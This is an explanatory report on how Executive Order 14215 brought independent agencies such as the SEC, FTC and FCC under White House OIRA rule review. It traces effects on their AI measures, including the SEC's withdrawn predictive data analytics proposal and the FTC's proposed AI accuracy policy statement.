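# Executive Order 14215 and White House review of independent agencies' AI rules

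## How White House rule review reached the independent agencies, 1981 to April 2025

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on February 18, 2025. It requires independent agencies, which are US regulators that have traditionally worked at some distance from the President, to send their significant rules to a White House office before publishing them. Ordinary government departments have done this since the 1980s. The independent agencies include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. The order does not mention artificial intelligence, but it matters for AI policy because all three commissions have taken up measures on AI, and a measure that once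 needed only a majority of commissioners may now also need White House clearance.

### Rules, reviewers and independent agencies

Federal agencies write rules, also called regulations, under powers Congress has given them. A valid rule binds people and companies much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out the usual steps for making a rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The public then typically has at least 30 days to comment. The agency must consider the comments and may change its text. It then publishes the final rule with an explanation of the rule's basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. Agencies can skip these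 steps for guidance documents, in which they state a policy or explain how they read the law. They can also add earlier steps, such as a notice of inquiry, in which they ask the public questions before any rule text exists.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews draft rules before the public sees them. It is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. OIRA staff check whether a rule's benefits justify its costs and whether it fits the President's policies, and they collect other agencies' views. In *Trump wants to change the way the White House handles government regulations* (Romer, 2025), Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, joked that the office has to "wear the black hat", meaning play the villain.

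Independent agencies differ from other agencies mostly in how Congress structured their leadership. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Is Coming for US Independent Regulators* lists the usual features: a board of several members, staggered terms of five to 14 years, seats for more than one party, and a rule that the President may dismiss a member only "for cause", meaning neglect of duty or malfeasance. Not every agency has them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), published three months before the Supreme Court ruled on such protections, counted 33 executive-branch boards and commissions with at least one full-time, Senate-confirmed member. Only 16 of them, including the FTC, had a for-cause clause in their statutes. The SEC and FCC did not, although officials had long treated most regulatory commissioners as if they had the same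 protection.

Corey Frayer, who worked at the SEC under President Joe Biden, told Romer that a President could voice an opinion about an independent agency's rule but had no way to enforce that opinion. White House rule review gives the President a way to enforce it.

### The exemption, 1981 to 2025

President Ronald Reagan set up the modern system of White House rule review with Executive Order 12291 of February 17, 1981. Agencies had to send OMB their proposed and final rules, with a full analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. But the order defined "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress had listed by name in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. The Reagan Library has the order's text on its page for *Proclamation 4820* (1981).

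Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order on September 30, 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs the process. Clinton limited review to "significant" actions and kept the exemption for independent agencies. But the original text, copied in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Executive Order #12866*, included those agencies in the requirements for two planning documents, a published agenda of coming rules and an annual regulatory plan. So from 1993 the SEC and FCC had to tell the White House what they were working on, but did not have to submit drafts.

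Later Presidents also left independent agencies' draft rules outside White House review. Barack Obama came closest to changing this in 2011 with an order, reproduced in JURIST's *Regulation and Independent Regulatory Agencies*, which said that independent agencies "should" publish plans for re-examining their existing rules. The plans were voluntary, and the order did not cover new drafts. *Presidential Oversight of Independent Agency Rulemaking* (Osuch, 2025), a review of the scholarly literature, found that every President since Clinton had made the same choice. Whether the law ever required them to exempt these agencies is disputed.

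The idea of ending the exemption did not begin with Trump either. Dudley had called for a similar reform in a 2018 op-ed, written with a Clinton-era OIRA administrator, and told Romer that former administrators of both parties supported it. Dudley expected the change to bring more thorough analysis and better rules, while Frayer called it "a terrible idea" that would undermine trust in American financial markets. They were partly discussing different effects of the 2025 order, with Dudley focused on the quality of the economic analysis and Frayer on who has the final say.

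### What the order changed

Clinton's Executive Order 12866 covered every federal "agency" under the paperwork statute "other than those considered to be independent regulatory agencies". The central change in Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), is that Section 3 removes this exception. It also adds the Federal Election Commission by name. The SEC, FTC and FCC then had to meet every requirement that Executive Order 12866 already placed on the Department of Transportation.

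The Federal Reserve keeps part of its exemption. The order does not cover its monetary policy, such as decisions on interest rates. It does cover the Fed's supervision and regulation of financial institutions, so a significant rule on how banks must operate needs White House review. The same governors do both jobs. In April 2025, Insurance Journal quoted Peter Shane, an emeritus law professor at Ohio State University, as saying that members of the Fed "cannot be half-fired, half-empowered." He doubted that the theory of presidential control behind the order could apply to only part of their work.

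Section 4 requires the OMB director to set performance standards and management objectives for the heads of independent agencies, and to report to the President on how well they meet them. It is one of three further sections that do not concern the review of drafts.

Congress appropriates an agency's budget, but OMB releases the funds through apportionments, which set how much the agency may spend in a given period or on a given purpose. Section 5 of the order tells the OMB director to check the agencies' spending against the President's priorities and adjust apportionments to advance them. The director may bar an agency from spending on a particular activity or project this way, so long as the restriction is "consistent with law". On paper this power reaches further than rule review, because it could stop work that never leads to a rule, such as a study or an investigation.

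Section 6 builds regular contact. The chairs of independent agencies must consult OMB and two White House policy councils, one for domestic and one for economic policy. Each agency must create a post of White House Liaison, in a category of the civil service that administrations use for political appointees. Chairs must also send their agencies' strategic plans to OMB for clearance before making them final. (Section 7, on who interprets the law for the executive branch, belongs to the legal debate.)

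The order ends with the customary limits. It does not impair any authority that a statute gives an agency, and outside parties cannot sue to enforce it. A company therefore cannot ask a court to strike down a commission's rule merely because the commission did not submit it to OIRA for review.

### One draft rule, step by step

Jeffrey B. Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, issued the working instructions on April 17, 2025, in OMB memorandum M-25-24, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025). The memorandum has 25 pages of questions and answers and covers only rule review. Clark left guidance on performance standards, apportionments and White House consultation for later. The memorandum reproduces the statutory list of 19 independent agencies, which includes the Interstate Commerce Commission, though Congress abolished it in 1995. The agencies received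 the memorandum on a Thursday and had to comply in full by the following Monday, April 21.

Suppose a commission's staff write a proposed rule requiring companies to tell customers when software, not a person, has turned down their application. Before anything goes to the White House, a senior official whom Clark calls the "Regulatory Second", usually a career civil servant, checks the draft against the Administrative Procedure Act and OMB's standards for economic analysis. A "Regulatory Policy Officer", generally a political appointee who reports to the agency head, follows the rule at every stage.

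The commission then asks OIRA for a significance determination, listing its planned actions and marking whether it considers each one significant. The OIRA desk officer who handles that agency has 10 business days to decide or ask questions. Under Clinton's order, an action that the agency had not marked as significant escaped review unless OIRA objected within those 10 days. But Clark told the newly covered agencies not to disclose a draft until OIRA had made its determination.

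A draft is significant if it meets any one of four tests, that is, if it may:

1. affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector of it, competition, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments;
2. seriously conflict with what another agency is doing or planning;
3. substantially change what federal benefits, grants, loans or user fees cost the budget, or what their recipients are entitled to or must do;
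4. raise "novel legal or policy issues" arising from legal mandates, the President's priorities or the principles of Executive Order 12866.

The imaginary rule on automated refusals might cost companies far less than $100 million a year and still qualify as novel. Most AI rules would probably qualify, since the technology is new and few older rules address it. Clark widened the test. OIRA would read it together with the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. OIRA would also count rules that raise significant issues of federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. A federal rule that displaced state AI laws would raise such issues. If OIRA finds that a draft meets none of the tests, the commission may publish it.

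Every significant draft needs an assessment of its costs and benefits. A draft that reaches the $100 million threshold needs a fuller one, which quantifies the effects as far as possible and compares the rule with feasible alternatives. OMB's Circular A-4 sets out the method. Analysts first describe the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule, and then measure how the rule would change it. They should not assume that a market has failed and that the rule would fix it. They also discount future sums to present values at both 3 and 7 percent a year. A benefit of $100 million in ten years is worth about $74 million today at 3 percent (100 divided by 1.03 to the tenth power) and about $51 million at 7 percent. A rule with early costs and distant benefits can therefore show a net benefit at 3 percent and a net cost at 7 percent. Agencies must generally do the analysis even where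 a statute forbids them to base the decision on cost because, in Clark's reasoning, the public should still see the likely consequences.

The commission now submits the complete package, which must represent the view of the agency as a whole. The desk officer sends it to other agencies and White House offices with an interest in the subject, and they review its legal soundness, the quality of its analysis and its consistency with the President's priorities. OIRA relays comments back and forth until the parties settle them. Review may take up to 90 days, though OMB later set targets of 28 and 14 days for deregulatory actions, according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). Clinton's order allows 10 working days for notices of inquiry and other preliminary documents.

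Under that order, the agency may publish if the review period ends before OIRA returns the draft. But the OMB director can extend the period once by 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for more time. Clark called the 90 days presumptive, acknowledged that some reviews run longer, and told agencies to publish only after OIRA had finished.

OIRA may clear a draft rule, with or without changes by the agency, or find that it was not subject to review. It may also return the draft with a letter explaining why, for instance because the analysis is weak or the rule departs from the President's policies. The agency may also withdraw the draft. If the agency and OIRA cannot agree, Executive Order 12866 sends the dispute to the President, or to the Vice President acting at the President's request. Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA under Clinton, said in Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the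 OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and 'Cumbersome'* (2025) that disputes rarely rose that high, and that this step would not happen with a truly independent agency. For a commission, the possibility of this step may therefore matter more than its actual use, because both sides know who would decide.

Once OIRA has cleared the draft, the commission can publish the proposal and take public comments. It may revise the rule in response, but the final version must go through the same process. Clark also applied this to rules already in progress, so a commission that had published a proposal before April 2025 had to go to OIRA before making it final.

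### Inquiries, guidance and exemptions

Review covers much more than binding rules. The 1993 order already covered notices of inquiry and advance notices of proposed rulemaking, because they are expected to lead to rules. Clark added guidance documents, wherever the agency publishes them, if they state a general policy or interpretation and aim to affect companies' future behavior. To include them, the memorandum defines a significant action more loosely. The text that HHS reproduces refers to an action "likely to result in a rule" that may meet one of the tests, and Clark's version omits the quoted words. A policy statement on how an old statute applies to AI can therefore need White House clearance even though it binds nobody and needs no public comment.

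Some agency actions remain outside OIRA review. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules made through formal, trial-like hearings, most rules on military or foreign affairs, rules on an agency's own organization and staff, and any category that the OIRA administrator chooses to exempt. Clark's definition of guidance also excludes decisions in individual cases, internal instructions with no substantial effect on outsiders, and legal advice within the executive branch. The exclusion of individual cases matters for AI because a commission can also make policy by proceeding against one company at a time, without OIRA review.

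### Votes, statements and what the public sees

For four decades, OIRA had dealt with departments run by a single head, who can accept a change alone. Commissions act by vote, and the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires them to open their meetings to the public, with exceptions. Relying on a 2019 Justice Department opinion, Clark concluded that talks between OIRA and an agency's staff or chair do not count as meetings under the Act. The commissioners may still have to vote on changes resulting from the review, and Clark advised them to do so in "a single concluding vote." If they make substantive changes after OIRA has finished, the draft goes back to OIRA.

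Commissions had to rewrite their procedures to fit the order. Under its 2026 procedures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a draft note of the commission's decision to send certain significant final rules to OIRA for review.

The FCC had more to change, because it was used to publishing drafts before voting on them. Communications Daily's *FCC Under Pressure to Make More Drafts Available After Circulation* (2024) recounts that in 2017 Ajit Pai, then the chairman, began releasing drafts three weeks before the meeting at which commissioners would vote. Companies and advocates could read the text and argue for changes. Clark told all the newly covered agencies that "under no circumstances" should they disclose a draft before review is complete, unless a statute requires it. Many commissioners had also routinely issued statements after a vote, including dissents. They could now say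 that they had voted to send a rule to OIRA, but not what was in it.

Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge expected OIRA review to make bargaining inside the FCC harder. Chairs often win votes from the other party by adding questions to a proposal or softening a rule, Feld told Communications Daily, and such a deal is worth less if OIRA can undo it. Randolph May of the Free State Foundation, a think tank, expected less disruption. He said it was "unrealistic" to think that the FCC, with or without OIRA review, would propose a rule it knew to be at odds with the administration's agenda. May's argument is strongest when the chair shares the President's aims, as Brendan Carr of the FCC did, but it is weaker for the details of a rule, on which even a loyal chair may disagree with the White House.

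During review, the public sees a listing on a government website, reginfo.gov, instead of the draft rule. A typical entry on OIRA's list, from June 2026, gives the agency, the title ("Critical Technologies Controls"), the stage (final rule) and the date OIRA received it. It also shows that the rule is not economically significant and has no legal deadline. When review ends, the site adds the date and the outcome. Anyone may ask for a meeting with OIRA to present views on a listed rule. Officials listen and may ask questions but will not discuss the rule's contents. OIRA then publishes the meeting's date, subject and attendees, along with any papers they provided. Members of Congress must follow the same procedure. In Feld's view, these meetings opened "another battleground" for companies that can afford to lobby twice.

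After publication, OIRA will also release, on request, letters between senior officials and the draft that the agency first submitted, so that readers can compare the text before and after review. Clark treated most other documents from the review as confidential. Clinton's order requires more disclosure. OIRA must release all documents it exchanged with the agency, and the agency must identify the changes OIRA suggested.

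OIRA's list soon became a source of news for people who follow these commissions. Ervine (2026), writing for securities lawyers, called OIRA "our new regulatory crystal ball" because a listing hints at what the SEC will propose next. The new order of events was visible at the FCC within two months, when a proposed rule on modernizing emergency alerts appeared on OIRA's website in June 2025. Communications Daily's *OIRA Listing Shows Planned FCC Rule on Emergency Alerts* (2025) found no matching item on the FCC's public list of drafts before the commissioners.

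## The SEC's predictive data analytics proposal, July 2023 to its withdrawal in June 2025

When Trump signed the order in February 2025, the SEC's proposal on AI had been pending for nearly 19 months. It would have stopped stockbrokers and investment advisers from using software that put their own profits ahead of their customers' interests. The SEC withdrew it on June 12, 2025, less than eight weeks after the newly covered agencies had to start sending their drafts to OIRA. The change of leadership at the SEC explains the withdrawal better than the order does, despite the close timing.

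### The conflict and the proposed cure

A broker paid for each trade earns more when its customers trade often, even if the trading doesn't benefit them. An adviser who charges a percentage of the assets in an account has a reason to persuade clients to move their retirement savings there. These conflicts of interest are much older than AI, but the SEC argued in its proposing release, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), that software could spread them faster and hide them better. For example, a model might come to recommend whatever earned the firm the most, and pass that advice to thousands of people through a chatbot before anyone at the firm noticed.

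The rule would have applied whenever a firm used "covered technology" to deal with an investor. Covered technology meant any algorithm, model or comparable method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC intended the definition to cover machine learning and large language models, and also a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to suggest a mix of assets. The definition excluded tools that only inform, such as a web page showing an account balance, and chatbots that only reset passwords. Back-office software, such as a program that routes orders, would have fallen outside the rule because firms do not use it to deal with investors.

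Under the proposal, a conflict of interest existed if the technology took any interest of the firm or its staff into account, however little weight it gave that interest. The firm would have had to look for such conflicts and test the technology before first use, before any material change and periodically after that. It would then have had to decide whether each conflict put its own interest ahead of investors' interests, which many would not. The SEC gave the example of an app that urges customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only once they have withdrawn a certain amount of money that earns the firm fees. This is a conflict because the trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue. But if the message mainly keeps people from panicking, the firm could reasonably keep the message unchanged.

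Where the firm's interest came first, the firm had to promptly "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" the conflict. It could eliminate the conflict by ending the practice or removing its own interest from the factors the software used, or neutralize it by leaving that interest in and offsetting it, for instance by giving more weight to the investor's costs. Telling customers about the conflict was not enough. A firm that could not work out whether a model favored it was generally expected to assume that it did.

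The firm would also have had to keep records that SEC examiners could check: a list of every covered technology, the methods and results of its tests, the reasoning behind each decision, each remedy for a conflict of interest, and each time someone altered, overrode or disabled a tool. Advisers would have kept these records for at least five years and brokers for six.

### A trading app under the proposed rule

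Suppose a brokerage app has 100,000 customers who each make four trades a month. The wholesaler that executes each trade pays the broker 50 cents. The broker trains a model to choose which notifications to send each customer so that customers trade more, and the average rises to six trades a month. The broker now earns an extra $100,000 a month.

The model is covered technology because it guides investment behavior, and a notification counts as dealing with an investor even if it recommends nothing. There is a conflict even if no revenue figure is fed into the model, because the SEC said that a firm's revenue could enter indirectly, through incentives to trade more.

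To find out whether the model's use of trading volume matters, the broker could run an A/B test, sending one group the notifications the model selects and another group those selected by a version that ignores trading volume. If the first group trades more and ends up with less money after costs, the broker would struggle to deny that it had put its own interest first. It could then retrain the model without trading volume, or keep trading volume and give customers' costs and risk-adjusted returns enough weight to cancel the bias. Replacing trading volume with another measure that tracks revenue, such as minutes spent in the app, would not fix the problem.

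The proposal exempted conflicts that arise only because a firm wants people to open an account. It still covered nudging them toward options or margin accounts, which can be especially profitable for the firm.

### What compliance would have cost

The SEC divided firms into those with simple tools, such as spreadsheets and basic algorithms, and those with complex ones, such as machine learning. It put about nine in ten firms in the simple group.

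| Estimated cost per firm | Simple tools | Complex tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and curing conflicts, initial | $11,150 | $156,100 |
| Finding and curing conflicts, per year | $5,575 | $78,050 |
| Policies, written descriptions, reviews and records, per year (average for all firms) | $43,417 | $43,417 |
| Number of firms | 16,182 | 1,798 |

Finding and addressing conflicts of interest would have cost firms a total of about $461 million at the start and $231 million a year. Policies and records would have cost another $780 million a year, more than three-quarters of the annual total. A small adviser with a few spreadsheets would have spent nearly eight times as much on documentation as on finding and addressing conflicts.

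These totals are rough. A note in the release gives 17,719 firms with simple tools instead of 16,182, apparently because every registered adviser is counted in that group. The higher number would add only about $9 million a year to the cost of handling conflicts. The SEC described the benefits to investors but did not put a dollar value on them.

### The vote and the arguments

On July 26, 2023, the Commission voted 3 to 2 to propose the rule, with Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes New Rules With Heightened Conflict of Interest Standards* (2023). Gary Gensler, then the chair, defended it in an SEC press release (2023) as a way to hold firms to their existing obligations "regardless of the technology used". Comments were due by October 10. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, filed a letter that day, according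 to its *Joint Trades' Comment Letter on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*.

The breadth of the definition was an obvious target for criticism, and the SEC itself asked the public whether the rule should exempt a model trained on, for example, every book in the English language, if the firm had no reason to think the books favored it. An exemption would have spared firms from searching for conflicts in more data than anyone could read, but the SEC worried that firms might then avoid testing so that they wouldn't learn anything that would disqualify them. It also argued that one self-interested factor among thousands may or may not change the result, and that only a broad definition followed by testing would show whether it did. This is a good argument for testing complex models, but a much weaker one for testing spreadsheets, where a person can read the formula.

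The law firm Dechert warned in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* that firms would have to set up "extensive governance and testing regimes". The SEC conceded that some firms might give up useful tools that had no conflicts of interest because proving this was too expensive, and that small firms would find the fixed costs harder to bear than large ones. It answered that firms could choose their own methods, with light checks for simple tools, and that competition among software suppliers might bring prices down.

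The deepest disagreement was about disclosure. Much of American securities law lets a firm keep a conflict of interest if it properly discloses it to the customer. When the SEC asked the public about app features in 2021, Morgan Stanley's wealth management business pointed to existing protections and suggested that any changes be "technology neutral" adjustments to them. An investor rights clinic at the University of Miami wanted stronger disclosure, including warnings to customers when a firm was likely to act against their positions. Pace University reported that many of its survey respondents thought such features had influenced their decisions.

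The SEC gave two reasons why disclosure would fall short. First, an app can contact people so often, and adapt to them so quickly, that a general warning would be too vague and a warning each time would be too much to read. Second, some prompts work through habit or impulse rather than ignorance, so more information may not weaken them. The release cited a 2004 experiment by FTC staff in which disclosing mortgage brokers' pay led customers to choose more expensive loans and turned them against brokers' loans even when those were cheaper. The experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, but it tested mortgage paperwork, not trading apps, and it did not compare disclosure with a duty to remove the conflict of interest, which was the choice before the SEC.

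### The withdrawal

In a June 12, 2025 notice posted as *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said that it "does not intend to issue final rules with respect to these proposals" and that, if it returns to any of the subjects, "it will issue a new proposed rule." The withdrawal took effect on June 17.

The notice covered 14 proposals, which the law firm Proskauer listed. Most had nothing to do with AI, including those on the safekeeping of clients' assets, environmental and social claims by funds, the handling of small investors' orders, and shareholder proposals. A few would have affected firms' use of AI indirectly. One would have required advisers to vet and monitor important outside suppliers, which could include suppliers of AI models, and others dealt with cybersecurity.

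The promise of a new proposal matters because, according to Proskauer, the SEC had several times under the previous administration reopened comments on an old proposal and then gone straight to a final rule. A future Commission that wanted to revive the 2023 text would now have to publish a new proposal first. Proskauer thought the spread of AI might eventually lead the SEC to act, though probably with a rule of quite different scope and burden.

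### The duties that remain

The withdrawal left existing law unchanged, and that law applies whether a person or a program gives the advice. As the SEC described it in 2023, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, who must put the client's interest first throughout their relationship. The adviser must eliminate conflicts or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If a model is too complex for such disclosure, the adviser must reduce the conflict by other means.

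Brokers have a narrower duty under Regulation Best Interest, a rule the SEC adopted in 2019. When they recommend a security or strategy to an ordinary customer, they must act in that customer's best interest and have policies for dealing with conflicts. The duty does not apply when they make no recommendation. Robinhood, a trading app, noted in 2021 that the SEC had said the regulation did not cover its model, in which customers make their own choices. Such firms must still obey the general bans on fraud and the rules on fair dealing and communications with the public set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

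The notifications in the trading-app example fall into this gap if they don't amount to recommendations. The SEC considered limiting its rule to brokers' dealings that don't involve a recommendation, but rejected the idea, partly because casual prompts would then have faced stricter rules than actual recommendations.

### Whether the order caused the withdrawal

The timing is consistent with White House review having contributed to the withdrawal, since OIRA began reviewing the SEC's drafts in April 2025 and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June. Under Clark's instructions, a final version of the 2023 rule would also have had to go through OIRA, which would probably have been unreceptive to a costly rule from the Biden years. But this would have mattered only if the Commission still wanted to finish the rule.

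By then the proposal no longer had a majority on the Commission. Gensler left on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office. Uyeda served as acting chairman until Paul Atkins, Trump's choice, took over in April. Two of the four commissioners in June, Peirce and Uyeda, had voted against the proposal in 2023. Proskauer wrote that most observers had already doubted that this Commission would adopt any of the 14 proposals. New presidents had long been able to change the SEC's direction by choosing its chair, without Executive Order 14215.

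The list also suggests that new leadership was clearing out its predecessor's work. All but one of the proposals date from Gensler's time. The exception, on the security of a trading database, is from October 2020, although the SEC described the whole group in its notice as issued between March 2022 and November 2023. The SEC could also drop proposals without a White House review. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the notice omitted a 2022 plan for mutual funds, which the SEC's spring 2024 agenda, under Gensler, had already marked as withdrawn and due for a new proposal.

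The SEC gave no reason for the withdrawal and mentioned neither OIRA nor the order. White House officials may have encouraged the withdrawal in private. A record on reginfo.gov that OIRA had reviewed the notice would not prove that they did, because agencies also submit actions they have decided on themselves. Still, the new majority had the motive and the votes to drop the rule without the order, so the order probably made little difference.

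### How OIRA would treat a new version

Under Executive Order 14215, the SEC would have to send a new version of the proposal to OIRA in full if it met any of the four tests of significance. OIRA's role in 2023 was limited, because the Paperwork Reduction Act required the SEC to submit only the proposal's record-keeping requirements to OMB for approval. The rest of the rule needed only three commissioners' votes.

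The 2023 text would exceed the first test's $100 million threshold several times over. The conflict work alone would cost $231 million a year, and adding policies and records brings the total to about $1 billion, even if some of that work overlaps. The SEC did not draw this conclusion in 2023, but it asked the public for evidence on whether the proposal was a "major" rule under a separate statute with the same $100 million threshold.

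Narrowing the rule would not easily bring it below the threshold. If it covered only the 1,798 firms with complex tools, it would still cost about $218 million a year, based on the SEC's figures. If it covered only the 258 brokers among them, the cost would fall to about $31 million. Even that version would probably count as significant under the fourth test, for novel legal or policy issues, because it would replace disclosure with a duty to cure conflicts and extend that duty to prompts that make no recommendation. The other two tests matter less here because the proposal did not affect federal benefits, grants, loans or fees, and the cost figures don't show whether it would conflict with another agency's plans.

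Crossing the $100 million threshold would also require the SEC to write the fuller analysis that OMB expects for costly rules. In the 2023 release, the SEC estimated costs of about $1 billion a year but gave no dollar figure for benefits. It would need to estimate how much investors lose to software that favors firms' interests over theirs, perhaps using A/B tests like the one in the trading-app example, though the firms hold most of that data.

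## Review in practice and the AI measures of the FTC and FCC, 2025 to 2026

OIRA's early reviews of independent agencies' rules were quick, averaging 17 days over the first six months. In May 2025 it reviewed an FCC rule for the first time since 1982. The White House had asked for the main AI measures at the FTC and FCC, so they raise a different issue from delay.

### How long reviews take

Slower rulemaking was one of the main fears about the new system. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge told Communications Daily in May 2025 that review would certainly slow the FCC. Sharon Block, who was acting head of OIRA under Biden, pointed out that neither Congress nor the drafters of Clinton's order had planned for OIRA to review commissions. Paul Ray, who ran OIRA for part of Trump's first term, expected little delay. He said agencies spend most of a rulemaking's time drafting the proposal and answering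 comments, and that better coordination makes up for any weeks or months that review adds.

The early evidence supported Ray. An August 2025 post on the blog Global Policy Watch, which Dunshee quoted in *SEC Proposal Watch* (2026), found that no review had taken longer than 29 days, while Clinton's order allows 90. The figures exclude the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the blog treated as a special case.

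Dunshee, who writes for corporate lawyers, doubted that reviews were still going so smoothly. The SEC sent OIRA proposals on crypto assets and half-yearly company reports in late March 2026, and Dunshee was still waiting for both on April 20. By then OIRA had had them for at least 20 days, longer than the earlier average, but two proposals are too few to show that review has slowed.

These averages also leave out the time spent on the significance determination and the agency's cost-benefit analysis, because they count only from when OIRA receives the complete package. A slow review delays votes at the SEC too, since its commissioners wait for OIRA to finish before voting.

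OIRA may finish a review quickly because it has no objections, because the agency accepts every change at once, or because staff wrote the draft to suit the White House from the start. A short review therefore does not show that OIRA changed little. When a chair already shares the President's aims, as Brendan Carr does at the FCC, quick reviews are weak evidence of how OIRA would treat a commission whose majority disagreed with the President. Even comparing the submitted draft with the published rule would miss changes the agency made before submission.

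### Why repeals move faster

Two other policies favor repeals over new requirements. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on January 31, 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. In October 2025, OMB's memorandum M-25-36 set the limits of 28 and 14 days for reviews of deregulatory actions.

A commission that wants to impose a new duty on AI companies must therefore identify ten rules to repeal and allow up to 90 days for review. One that wants to repeal an AI rule can expect an answer within four weeks, and the repeal counts toward its ten-for-one target. The memorandum is not the reason for the 17-day average, because OIRA was already working that fast before October.

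### The AI tasks in Executive Order 14365

Review lets the White House block or change what a commission proposes. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, Trump went further and told two commissions what to work on. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targeted state AI laws. Its main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which Trump said could "force AI models to produce false results", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

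The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the FTC Act applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when the Act preempts, or displaces, state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The order also told the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would preempt conflicting state laws. Under this wording, the FCC could decide against a standard, but the FTC had less freedom because it had to explain when the Act preempts state laws rather than decide whether it does.

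### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's AI policy statement was due on March 11, 2026, and some accounts, such as AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), wrongly say the FTC issued it that day. The FTC released a proposed statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, according to its own announcement (2026). It took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

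In a March 2026 letter, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement*, the think tank TechFreedom asked the FTC to take public comments. Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but at the time it had only two, both from the same party. TechFreedom argued that public comments could partly make up for having no one on the Commission to dissent.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains how the FTC applied this test to AI. The FTC argued that marketing by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI leads people to expect the best answer the technology can give. It also argued that people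 rely on this, citing a figure that over 90 percent of users do not check AI answers. By this reasoning, a company would deceive users if it secretly trained its model to pursue some other aim.

The FTC gave the example of a developer who trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Hallucinations, which are wrong answers caused by the limits of the technology, do not count as deception by themselves, but a company could deceive people about how often they happen.

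A company may give its model other aims if it tells users. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that companies would have to repeat the disclosure.

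Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and advertises that it finds the best candidates. Tests show that older applicants get lower scores, and the developer adjusts the scores because it fears being sued under Colorado's law. If it doesn't tell its customers, it may have deceived them under the FTC's theory, and wanting to obey Colorado's law is no defense. There is no deception if it clearly tells every employer about the adjustment.

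Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that the legal analysis is narrower than the FTC's language suggests. It applies to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' outputs, so an openly partisan chatbot would not break the law for being partisan.

### Whether the FTC Act displaces Colorado's law

In May 2026 Colorado repealed and rewrote the law that Trump had criticized, after xAI had sued, the Justice Department had joined the case and a federal court had blocked enforcement. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. In its proposed statement, the FTC acknowledged the revision but wrote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because developers could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

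The FTC also conceded that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. It relied instead on implied preemption, which overrides a state law if nobody can obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals.

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021, argued that the agency's disclosure option undermines this claim. In the *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agreed that undisclosed aims can deceive consumers. But a company, such as the developer of the hiring software, can adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and then disclose the adjustment to satisfy the FTC.

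Arnold & Porter suggested the FTC might answer that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully, and so obstruct the federal law even if a company could technically obey both. Sayyed did not think the burden of disclosure was enough to displace a state law. That seems right on the evidence so far. The FTC would have a better case if it could show that people remain misled even after a prominent disclosure, but its proposal depends on prominent disclosures working.

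Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia also asked the FTC to drop the statement, in a July 31 letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They argued that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law preempts state law. They also disputed that a model has a neutral output for state law to distort, because developers shape the output by choosing the training data and adjusting the model afterward. They added that customers expect a product to be lawful, so a hiring tool that rejects older applicants could itself be deceptive if its maker sold it as a lawful way to screen applicants.

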